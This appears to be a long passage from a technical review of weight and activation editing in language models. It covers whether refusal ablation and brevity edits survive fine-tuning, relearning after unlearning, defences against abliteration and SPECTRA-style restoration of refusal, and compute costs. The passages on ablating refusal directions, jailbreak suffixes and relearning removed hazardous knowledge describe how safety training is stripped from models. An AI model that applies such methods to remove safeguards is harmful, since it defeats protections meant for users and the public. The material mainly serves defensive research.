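| Model | Refusal: original, edited | After fine-tuning | After RLHF | Length: original, edited | After fine-tuning | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97, 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 82.2, 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.96, 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 169.8, 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
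| Llama 3 8B | 0.98, 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 129.6, 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.99, 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 30.8, 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 0.60, 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 126.5, 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |
| Mean | 0.90, 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 107.8, 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

To compare models, the paper calculates how much of the edit's effect remains:

preservation = (original − after training) / (original − edited)

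A preservation value of 1 means the full effect of the edit remains, and 0 means the behaviour has returned to its original level. A value above 1 means training has pushed the behaviour further in the direction of the edit. For refusal in Llama 3.2 3B after fine-tuning, preservation is (0.97 − 0.63) / (0.97 − 0.08) = 0.38.

Refusal ablation had a mean preservation of 0.31 after fine-tuning and 0.98 after RLHF. For brevity, the means were 0.73 and 1.03. Preservation of brevity after fine-tuning varied widely between models. The three Llama models kept the whole effect (1.00 to 1.22), while Qwen3 kept 0.29 of it and SOLAR kept none (−0.03). Qwen3's value is low partly because its original answers were very short; fine-tuning lengthened them by only about ten tokens.

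Qwen3 and SOLAR also kept the least of the refusal ablation, possibly because they were the two models in which the researchers had only partly ablated refusal. But all five models received the same type of brevity edit, and these two kept the least of it too, which suggests that the models themselves differ.

The researchers trained unedited models for comparison. RLHF alone shortened these models' answers to a mean of 95.9 tokens, while the edited models averaged 59.4 after RLHF, so most of the brevity came from the edit. For fine-tuning, the paper gives the unedited models' refusal rates but not their answer lengths. Two of the edited Llama models became briefer during fine-tuning, so OpenOrca may encourage short answers, and the 0.73 may overstate how well the edit lasted.

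The difference between fine-tuning and RLHF does not show that RLHF preserves edits better, because the two used different data and training settings. Fine-tuning ran for 1,024 steps, compared with about 420 for RLHF, and its learning rate was ten times as high. The OpenOrca data contained an estimated 260 refusals for the model to imitate. The RLHF data supplied only prompts, so if an edited model almost never refused, there were few refusals to reward.

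Glass and colleagues conclude that an edit wears off faster when the training data counteracts it. This fits the results, since OpenOrca contains refusals but little that specifically encourages long answers. But one edit removed a behaviour and the other strengthened one, which could also explain why they wore off at different rates. A direct test would vary only the share of refusals in the data.

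### The behaviour returned but the edit remained

Training could have restored refusal by putting the deleted component back into the output matrices. To check, Glass and colleagues measured how strongly each matrix writes along the edited direction *d*, using the length of the vector *d*ᵀ*W*. Their vector recovery ratio is

ρ = (‖*d*ᵀ*W*(trained)‖ − ‖*d*ᵀ*W*(edited)‖) / (‖*d*ᵀ*W*(original)‖ − ‖*d*ᵀ*W*(edited)‖)

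It is 0 if the matrix writes as much along *d* as it did just after the edit, and 1 if it writes as much as in the original model. A second measure, the reversal fraction, compares the change *U* made by training with the change *E* made by the edit:

reversal fraction = −⟨*U*, *E*⟩ / ‖*E*‖²

Here ⟨*U*, *E*⟩ means multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and adding the results.

The two measures, ρ and the reversal fraction, can disagree. In the two-number example of ablation, *d*ᵀ*W* was (0.6, 1.4) before the edit and (0, 0) after it. If further training changes it to (0.06, 0.14), a tenth of the original pattern has returned, and both measures are 0.1. If training instead changes it to (0.14, −0.06), ρ is still 0.1 because the vector has the same length as (0.06, 0.14). But it is perpendicular to the original vector, so none of the original pattern has returned and the reversal fraction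 is 0.

Across the 20 training runs, ρ averaged 0.4% and never exceeded 1.9%. The reversal fraction averaged 0.09% and was highest, at 0.79%, in the SOLAR model whose refusal rate had returned completely. Training changed the matrices along *d* on average 2.9 times as much as along random directions, but this change was nearly at right angles to the original pattern.

These measurements show that training did not restore refusal by undoing the edit in the attention output matrices and MLP down-projections, but not how refusal came back. Glass and colleagues suppose that training restored it by another route, through either existing circuits or new ones. They also expect that *d* no longer controls the recovered refusal, so ablating *d* again would have little effect, but they did not test this.

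Alternatively, the models may still use *d*, with a small new signal in place of the old one. A matrix writes along *d* for many inputs unrelated to refusal, so a much weaker signal that appears only for harmful requests might be enough. Repeating the ablation on the trained models would help distinguish these explanations.

After further training, an owner needs to test the behaviour again, not just check that the edit is still in the weights. Where possible, it is safer to finish all other training before measuring the direction and making the edit. Glass and colleagues recommend run-time steering where the software allows it, because the owner can recalculate the vector after each round of training.

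### Whether a trained behaviour lasts longer

Glass and colleagues did not test a model trained to be brief, so their results cannot show whether distillation would have lasted longer than the edit. A fair comparison would make two copies of a model equally brief, one by amplification and the other by distillation, then train both on the same data.

Refusal offers some indirect evidence about whether trained behaviour survives further training, because developers normally instil it by training. The unedited models' mean refusal rate rose from 0.90 to 0.94 during the same fine-tuning that undid much of the ablation. But this was not an equal test, because the refusals in OpenOrca reinforced the trained behaviour and counteracted the edit.

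Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the data contains nothing harmful. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama 2 7B with a version that other developers had fine-tuned on medical text. At the layer examined, the medical version's activations separated harmful from harmless requests less clearly, and the layer wrote about a quarter less along the refusal direction. This loss came from changes in the inputs the layer received from earlier layers, and almost none of it from changes to the layer's own weights. A trained behaviour can therefore weaken even if the matrices that write it hardly change.

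A direction can also last through several stages of training. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) examined the publicly released intermediate versions of OLMo 2 1B, a small model. A working refusal direction was present after supervised fine-tuning and stayed closely aligned with the final model's direction through the later stages. This is a milder test than fine-tuning by an outsider, since the same developers planned all the stages.

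Whether a model keeps giving the short answers it learned through distillation therefore probably also depends on the later training data. An owner who expects others to train the model further could test whether the brevity survives by fine-tuning a copy on ordinary long answers.

### Whether the behaviour is gone or only suppressed

Researchers use relearning tests to find out whether knowledge or a behaviour is gone or only suppressed. They briefly train the changed model on the removed material, or on something related, and measure how quickly the knowledge or behaviour returns. Most of these tests concern removed knowledge, which is easier to score than behaviour.

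In a small controlled experiment, *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited a model's weights so that it no longer produced a memorised secret. Training the edited model on the secret made it produce the secret again within one to three steps, depending on which matrices the edit had changed. A probe could still detect the secret perfectly in the edited model's activations.

Larger models show partial recovery. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), two versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on those subjects after modest further training. According to the study, some models seem to resist relearning only because unlearning has damaged them so badly that they learn little of anything.

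Later training can revive forgotten material even when the training data doesn't contain it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) fine-tuned unlearned models on harmless text that resembled the forgotten text in either topic or sentence structure. The text with similar structure restored more of the forgotten material. In one case, structurally similar sentences brought back the forgotten keywords after a few updates, while sentences on the same topic never did. If habits behave the same way, examples that share only the form of an unwanted opening might help revive it.

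Unlearning may block a shared route to many facts but leave the facts in place, which would explain why further training can bring them back. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) discusses this view and finds that models tended to recover forgotten knowledge in fewer training steps when it was more accessible before relearning (a rank correlation of −0.70). Accessibility was more weakly correlated with how much they recovered (0.35). Some unlearning methods make recovery harder. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), models trained with the paper's method regained some of the material, but less than other models that had forgotten equally much.

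A model that quickly relearns a removed ability may have retained part of it, or may be capable enough to learn new material quickly. Telling these apart requires comparing its relearning speed with how fast a model that never had the ability learns it.

### Distilling an unlearned model into new weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, using small models whose training data they controlled. One model, with 100 million weights, learned English and Korean from a billion tokens of each. Another, which they call the oracle, learned only English. They wanted to remove Korean from the first model without harming its English.

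The researchers trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's output probabilities on both languages until the two models behaved almost identically. When they then trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which had started from random weights and had also learned to match the oracle, was about as slow as the oracle. All three had nearly the same outputs before the Korean training, so the difference came from what remained in the bilingual model's original weights. The result was similar when the researchers tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

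In practice, nobody has an oracle (a model trained without the unwanted data) for a large model. Lee and colleagues therefore applied ordinary unlearning methods to the original model and distilled the result into a randomly initialised student. These students relearned the removed abilities much more slowly than the unlearned models did, and in some cases almost as slowly as an oracle. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so it mostly doesn't acquire abilities that the teacher still has but does not show.

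Starting from random weights is expensive, because the student has to learn everything else again. A cheaper version, called UNDO, damages the unlearned model and repairs it by distillation:

θ(damaged) = (1 − α)θ(unlearned) + αβ*N*

Here *N* is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old model is lost. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 and a noise value of 0.20 give 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.06 × 0.20 = 0.212. Most of this result still comes from the old weight, which has been scaled down to 40% of its original value. The unlearned model then serves as the teacher, and training stops when the student regains at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the abilities to be kept, or after one pass through the training data.

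Higher values of α slowed relearning but made the repair take longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO made the model as resistant to relearning as one retrained from scratch on filtered data, with 60 to 80% of the computation that retraining took. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the original training data, whereas filtering requires labels for all of it.

The method was less successful on Gemma 2 2B, a released model. It slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge, but the model's average score on MMLU fell by 4.88%. Other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance to relearning and lost ability. Lee and colleagues suggest that they trained too little, since the repair used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

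Context distillation normally starts from the model's own weights, as did the bilingual student that relearned quickly. If habits behave like these abilities, using it to stop a model from praising every question probably suppresses the habit without deleting it. That may be enough for a matter of style, where nobody is trying to bring the habit back.

### Training a behaviour to resist ablation

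Developers who want refusal to survive ablation can train the model so that no single direction controls it. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that ablation works because most refusals are short and formulaic. They fine-tuned three models on longer refusals that first give a neutral overview of the topic, then decline the request and explain why. The training set had 4,289 of these refusals and 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers.

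| Model | Ordinary refusals: before, after ablation | Extended refusals: before, after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100%, 20.7% | 100%, 92.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 93.1%, 15.1% | 100%, 90.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 93.8%, 13.6% | 100%, 96.7% |

Ablation also lowered the MMLU scores of two of the retrained models by about five percentage points, compared with about one for the ordinary versions, which suggests that refusal had become more entangled with other abilities. The refusal rates may be somewhat too high, because a judge model classified answers only as safe or unsafe. An ablated model that gave the neutral overview and then stopped could have counted as refusing.

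Labunets examined why formulaic refusals are vulnerable. If every refusal in the training data begins with the same word, each example pushes the model's activations in much the same direction. The paper measures this concentration with the stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values (its strengths along perpendicular directions) divided by the largest of them. For a table that records which word each refusal begins with, this reduces to

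stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that begin with the most common word)

The value is 1 if all refusals begin with "I", and 4 if they are split equally among four openings.

To test whether varied openings make refusal harder to remove, Labunets trained OLMo 2 1B to refuse harmless chemistry questions, with between 1 and 16 different openings for the refusals. Among models with similar refusal rates, ablating one direction removed less of the refusal in those trained with more openings. The experiment used one small model and did not test removing several directions at once. Labunets considers varied refusals unlikely to be a complete defence.

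The same mechanism may apply to other habits. If so, praise that always begins with "Great question" should be easier to ablate than praise that takes many forms.

A more direct defence is to ablate refusal repeatedly during training. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, find a refusal direction, remove it while the model processes harmful requests, and train the model to refuse without it. They then find the next direction, remove both, and train again, for up to ten rounds. A KL penalty keeps the model close to the original on harmless requests.

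The table shows how often four models gave harmful answers after one direction was ablated, averaged over two ways of finding that direction. The last two columns show how many of 50 harmless but alarming requests the models answered without ablation.

| Model | Harmful answers: original | Harmful answers: retrained | Harmless requests answered: original | Harmless requests answered: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
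| Llama 2 7B | 65.0% | 0.8% | 72% | 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.5% | 8.5% | 98% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 92.0% | 0.8% | 98% | 88% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.0% | 0.0% | 100% | 76% |

All four retrained models became more cautious about harmless requests, especially Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B. In the retrained Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions found during training raised the rate of harmful answers only from 0 to 1%. In a version whose training had removed only the newest direction each time, the rate reached 97%. Having several refusal directions therefore did not protect the model unless it had also learned to refuse without the earlier ones. The last five directions were almost inactive in the final model, so it may partly refuse in ways that no linear method detects.

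Some released models resist simple ablation. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* found no single direction whose ablation stopped OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B from refusing and kept its text coherent. Ablating one direction turned 4% of refusals into coherent answers, and ablating another removed 88% of refusals only by making the text incoherent.

These defences make ablation less effective, but they do not prevent someone with the weights from removing the refusal through further training. Glass and colleagues note that deliberate fine-tuning can easily remove an open model's safety training.

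### Restoring refusal without retraining

If fine-tuning has weakened refusal by accident, a direct edit can strengthen it again. The method of Chhabra and colleagues, called SPECTRA, takes the refusal direction *r* from the original model, scaled here to length one, and changes output matrices in the fine-tuned model:

*W*′ = *W* + α*rr*ᵀΠ*W*

Π is a projection that keeps only the part of the matrix's output that lies in the directions most active on harmful requests. Without Π, the edit would be ordinary amplification. Suppose *r* = (0.6, 0.8) and Π keeps only the first number. If the matrix outputs (2, 1), Π leaves (2, 0), whose component along *r* is 1.2, so the edit adds 1.2α times *r*. If the matrix outputs (0, 1), Π leaves (0, 0) and the edit has no effect, even though (0, 1) has a component along *r*.

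Chhabra and colleagues tested the edit on five models that other developers had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded before and after the edit. The second column covers requests with a nonsense suffix optimised to stop the model from refusing, and the third covers harmful requests from the model's field.

| Model | Plain requests: before, after | With suffix: before, after | Own field: before, after | Change in false refusals (points) |
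|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, medicine | 0, 0 | 31, 6 | 28.8, 11.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, law | 0, 0 | 66, 43 | 17.0, 6.5 | −0.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, finance | 0, 0 | 62, 47 | 8.5, 7.1 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, medicine | 1, 0 | 36, 0 | 20.0, 5.4 | +0.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, finance | 21, 0 | 66, 1 | 71.8, 7.0 | +1.3 |

The Gemma models improved most. The Llama finance model hardly changed on finance requests. The Gemma finance model became slightly more vulnerable to one automated attack not shown here (from 8 to 10%), and it lost five points on a reading test, the largest decline on the general benchmarks.

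The original model's refusal direction worked better than the fine-tuned model's own. In a simpler test without Π on the medical Llama model, requests with the suffix succeeded 31% of the time before the edit, 25% after an edit with the fine-tuned model's direction, and 4% after an edit with the original's. This is a reason to keep a copy of the original model, or at least its refusal direction, when fine-tuning.

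SPECTRA needs no training but some tuning, since Chhabra and colleagues chose the strength α and the number of directions in Π separately for each model. Like amplification, it relies on a component already present in the model. The medical Llama model still had about three-quarters of its original signal along the refusal direction, so these results do not show whether the edit could restore refusal in a model that had lost the signal completely.

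## What each method costs

For a model with 8 billion weights, measuring a direction and editing the weights takes seconds on one data-centre GPU. A modest distillation takes most of an hour. The owner also has to find settings that work and test the result. With weight editing, these steps usually take far longer than the edit itself.

### Counting operations

A model with *N* weights takes about 2*N* operations to process a token in a forward pass, because it uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how the loss responds to each layer's input and to each weight. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) shows that each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass. Full training therefore takes about 6*N* operations per token. This count excludes the work of comparing tokens in the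 attention modules, which can be significant in long texts.

The table applies this to a model with 8 billion weights, assuming 200 prompts of 100 tokens each to measure the direction and 10 million tokens for training.

| Step | Operations | Compared with reading activations |
|---|---|---|
| Read activations from 200 prompts | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 1 |
| Generate 10 million tokens with a teacher of the same size | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 500 |
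| Train a LoRA adapter on them | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ | 1,000 |
| Train all the weights on them | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ | 1,500 |

Full training takes 1,500 times as much compute as reading the activations because it processes 500 times as many tokens and the backward pass triples the operations for each. Ablating the direction adds almost no compute. It takes about four operations for each of the 2.9 billion weights in the output matrices of Llama 3 8B, or 1.2 × 10¹⁰ in total, which is less than the model needs to process one token.

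A GPU that sustains 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would read the activations in 1.6 seconds and finish the full training in 40 minutes. Real runs can be much slower. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) reports that its steering method takes about 15 minutes and 40 GB of GPU memory to process 1,000 contrasting pairs of examples. At the assumed rate, an 8-billion-weight model would process 2,000 prompts of 100 tokens in 16 seconds, so prompt length and software efficiency matter a great deal.

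The computation needed to generate the teacher's answers depends on the teacher's size. A teacher with 70 billion weights needs 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations to write 10 million tokens, about three times as many as the student's full training. Filtering the answers adds to the computation because more of them must be generated. If the owner generates four answers to each prompt with the 8-billion-weight teacher and keeps one, generation takes 6.4 × 10¹⁷ operations.

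With a teacher of the same size, on-policy distillation of a model with *N* parameters takes 10*N* operations per token: 2*N* to generate the text, 2*N* to score it and 6*N* to train on it. For an 8-billion-parameter model, 10 million tokens take 8 × 10¹⁷ operations. The brevity experiment in *CRISP* used about 3,200 solutions, which would be roughly 10 million tokens if each solution averaged 3,000.

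LoRA training saves only about a third of the computation of full fine-tuning because the only large step it skips is calculating a gradient for each frozen weight. It still has to run the whole model forward and pass gradients back through every layer to reach the adapters in the earlier ones. For a square matrix with *n* rows and an adapter of rank *r*, Thinking Machines count 2*n*² + 6*nr* multiply-add steps, compared with 3*n*² for full fine-tuning. With *n* = 4,096 and *r* = 16, the ratio is 0.67.

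### Memory

At 16 bits per weight, the model takes 16 GB to run. Reading activations needs about the same, since it is an ordinary forward pass. Full training with Adam, the usual optimiser, commonly takes 16 bytes per weight:

- 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight and 2 for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight
- 8 bytes for two running averages that Adam uses to set the size of each update

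That makes 128 GB, not counting the activations stored for the backward pass. Recomputing activations when they are needed saves memory but can add almost another forward pass, which is up to a third more computation.

LoRA saves much more memory than computation because only the adapter needs gradients and running averages. The rank-16 adapter for Llama 3 8B has 41.9 million numbers, which take 0.67 GB at 16 bytes each. The adapter and the frozen model together take 16.7 GB, not counting activations. Making the adapter smaller would save little, because the frozen model takes up nearly all of that memory.

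The hardware in published experiments fits these estimates. Glass and colleagues trained all the weights of their models on four 80 GB GPUs. Their largest model has about 14 billion weights, so it would need about 224 GB by the same rule. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* used a single 80 GB GPU for 8-billion-weight models and a 40 GB one for smaller models.

### Data

Finding a direction requires few examples. Rank-one safety injection, for instance, used 50 pairs of prompts. Each prompt needs only a label for its group, whereas distillation needs complete answers or a teacher that can score the student's answers.

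In *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), steering made Llama 3.1 8B more truthful than a LoRA adapter did at every training-set size tested. The adapter's average score on four general tests also fell steadily as the training set grew, while the score with the paper's own steering method stayed close to the original model's. The comparison covers one model and one task, and it uses only small sets of contrasting examples, which suit steering. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) notes that few studies compare steering with fine-tuning.

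Steering can need as much data as fine-tuning, or more. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), the steering methods used one dataset to find the direction and another to tune its strength, while the fine-tuning methods used only the second. An owner can also use the same examples for both approaches. *Steer2Edit* (2026), which converts steering vectors into weight edits, trained its comparison models on the examples that supplied the vectors, keeping only those that showed the wanted behaviour. One of the behaviours was efficient reasoning, which is related to brevity.

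On-policy distillation can reuse prompts because the student generates a new answer each time. In Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a student trained on 5,120 answers to a single mathematics problem came close to its teacher's score on other problems. Reusing prompts reduces the number needed but not the amount of computing, and brevity training still needs varied prompts.

### Choosing the settings

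Glass and colleagues had to choose nine numbers for each brevity edit, which set the direction and its strength in different layers. They ran 200 trials with a search program that used earlier results to choose new settings. Trying every combination of three values for each number would have taken 3⁹ = 19,683 trials. In each trial they measured the length of the answers and the KL divergence from the original model on 100 ordinary prompts. They chose the edit with the lowest divergence among those that shortened answers by more than 35%.

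Suppose each trial processes 100 prompts of 100 tokens and generates a 100-token answer to each, then processes another 100 prompts to calculate the divergence. That is 30,000 tokens per trial and 6 million in total, or 9.6 × 10¹⁶ operations. The search takes 300 times as much compute as measuring the direction. With the search included in the edit, full training on 10 million tokens takes only five times as much compute as the edit.

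Complete removal takes less compute to tune because the owner doesn't have to choose a strength. An owner who wants to ablate the habit of praising questions could test one candidate direction from each of 32 layers using about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ operations.

Training a small adapter can take less compute than searching for the best edit. If the owner trains on 2,000 answers, at 200 tokens per example including the prompt, the total is 400,000 tokens. Generating the answers and training a LoRA adapter on them takes about 1.9 × 10¹⁶ operations, a fifth of what the 200-trial search takes. Training the adapter five times with different settings would still take less compute than the search. Whether 2,000 answers are enough depends on the behaviour.

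Training needs a search too, mainly for the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* tried five learning rates for each combination of model, method and task. Trying five rates with full training on 10 million tokens would take 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. A result from Thinking Machines can shorten the search. Across 14 models, the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best one for full training, and it depended little on the rank.

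Choosing the rank rarely takes a long search. According to research that Thinking Machines cite, a network can store about two bits per trained parameter, and text typically contains about one bit per token for a language model. The rank-16 adapter could therefore store about 84 million bits, while 10 million tokens contain about 10 million bits. In Thinking Machines' experiments, LoRA learned as well as full training when the adapter had enough capacity.

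Adapters in the attention modules alone did worse than adapters in the MLPs, even with about the same number of parameters (0.25 billion and 0.24 billion). An owner whose runtime supports only attention adapters may have to train more or accept a weaker result.

### Testing the result

Detecting a large change in answer length takes few prompts. Glass and colleagues used 300, and the 95% confidence interval for Llama 3.1 8B's answer length was 159 to 181 tokens before the edit and 79 to 92 after it. These intervals are far enough apart that many fewer prompts would have shown the difference.

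Detecting small side effects requires a much larger test. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, reducing the standard error of its score to half a percentage point takes 6,400 questions. At 300 tokens per question, including the answer, the test takes 3.1 × 10¹⁶ operations, nearly a hundred times as many as measuring the direction. A model that reasons at length could need ten times as many operations for the test. Both methods require this test, which further narrows the relative difference in compute between them.

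Counting tokens takes almost no effort, but the owner also needs a person or a judge model to check whether the shorter answers are complete. Glass and colleagues used a judge model to classify 3,000 answers as refusals or not, and allowed it up to 1,024 tokens for each. A simple search for stock phrases matched the judge's classification for 92.4% of them. The researchers reviewed roughly 46 of the disagreements, about a fifth, and found the judge right each time. A phrase search can't detect whether a short answer has left out something important, so testing brevity properly probably takes more work than testing refusal.

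### Reported costs of training

The most detailed published compute figures are for teaching reasoning, which takes far more training than a change of style. *On-Policy Distillation* cites Qwen3's developers, who report that reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU hours and raised an 8-billion-weight model's score on AIME 2024 from 55.0% to 67.6%. On-policy distillation took 1,800 GPU hours and reached 74.4%.

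Thinking Machines ran a similar experiment with a student that already scored 60%. On-policy distillation raised its score to 70% with about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations, counting both teacher and student. They estimate that training on answers the teacher had already written would have taken 9 times as many operations, or about 30 times as many if the teacher still had to write them. Both estimates extrapolate a trend from 400,000 prompts to 2 million, because they did not run the larger training.

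Their experiment used about 200 times as many operations as the on-policy estimate for 10 million tokens, so the reasoning figures are a poor guide to the compute needed to train a model to give shorter answers. Thinking Machines also point out that on-policy distillation can use unfinished answers, which reduces the compute further. To teach brevity, though, each answer has to run past the point where the teacher would stop, or the student won't learn to stop there.

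*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* also tested general instruction following, which is closer to an ordinary change of behaviour. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B for three passes over about 52,000 instructions with answers, then had a judge compare its answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, correcting for length. The model won 11.5% of comparisons after full training, 11.3% with the best small steering adapter and 10.5% with a rank-8 LoRA adapter. Each figure has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so there is little reason from this test to choose full training over an adapter.

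### When training is worth the extra cost

Training is worth paying for when the model lacks the behaviour, or when the behaviour depends on a condition or has many parts.

Thinking Machines used on-policy distillation to restore instruction following, a behaviour with many parts, in Qwen3-8B. Training the model on a mixture of company documents and ordinary conversations had lowered its score on an instruction-following test from 85% to 79%. They used the original model as the teacher, so they did not have to train a separate one. After distillation, the model's instruction-following score rose to 83%, and its score on questions about the company rose from 36% to 41%.

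For a simple behaviour that the model already shows when prompted, trying an edit first often makes sense. With the figures above, the edit and its search take 9.6 × 10¹⁶ operations, while distillation with a LoRA adapter takes 4.8 × 10¹⁷, including generating the teacher's answers. Trying the edit first reduces the expected compute if the edit has more than a 20% chance of being good enough. Including the 6,400-question test for both methods raises that threshold to about 25%. If 2,000 training answers are enough, distillation takes less compute than the search, and the owner can start with distillation.

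Heavy use can justify a more expensive method. The number of answers needed to recover the extra cost is

break-even answers = extra cost of the method / saving per answer

Suppose distillation makes answers ten tokens shorter than the edit does, with equal quality. Each answer then takes 1.6 × 10¹¹ fewer operations. Distillation itself takes 4.8 × 10¹⁷ − 9.6 × 10¹⁶ = 3.8 × 10¹⁷ more operations than the edit, so the shorter answers make up the difference after 2.4 million answers. A service that gives 100,000 answers a day would reach that number in 24 days, while one person asking 50 questions a day would need over 130 years.

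The same formula gives the number of requests after which replacing an instruction in the prompt saves computation overall. A 20-token instruction adds 3.2 × 10¹¹ operations to every request, so it would take 300,000 requests to save as much computation as the edit and its search use, and 1.5 million to save as much as distillation uses. The saving is much smaller on the many servers that store the processed form of a prompt shared by all requests. These calculations leave out staff time, which may cost more than the computing for a small project.

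### Keeping several behaviours

A server would need 161 GB of GPU memory to keep ten behaviours loaded as complete 16-bit checkpoints, but about 17 GB to keep one base model loaded with ten rank-16 adapters. An unmerged adapter of this size adds about 0.5% to the operations for each token. A merged checkpoint adds no operations, so it takes less computation to run if every user wants the same behaviour.

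The number of tests grows faster than the number of files. Ten behaviours form 45 pairs, and running the 6,400-question test on every pair would take 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, about as many as three full training runs. The owner can avoid most of these tests by allowing only the combinations that people use.

If the owner replaces the base model, the whole collection of directions or adapters has to be rebuilt. Measuring and tuning ten new directions would take about 9.6 × 10¹⁷ operations. Training ten new adapters would take 3.2 × 10¹⁸ operations if the owner has kept the teachers' answers, and 4.8 × 10¹⁸ if teachers of the same size have to generate them again.
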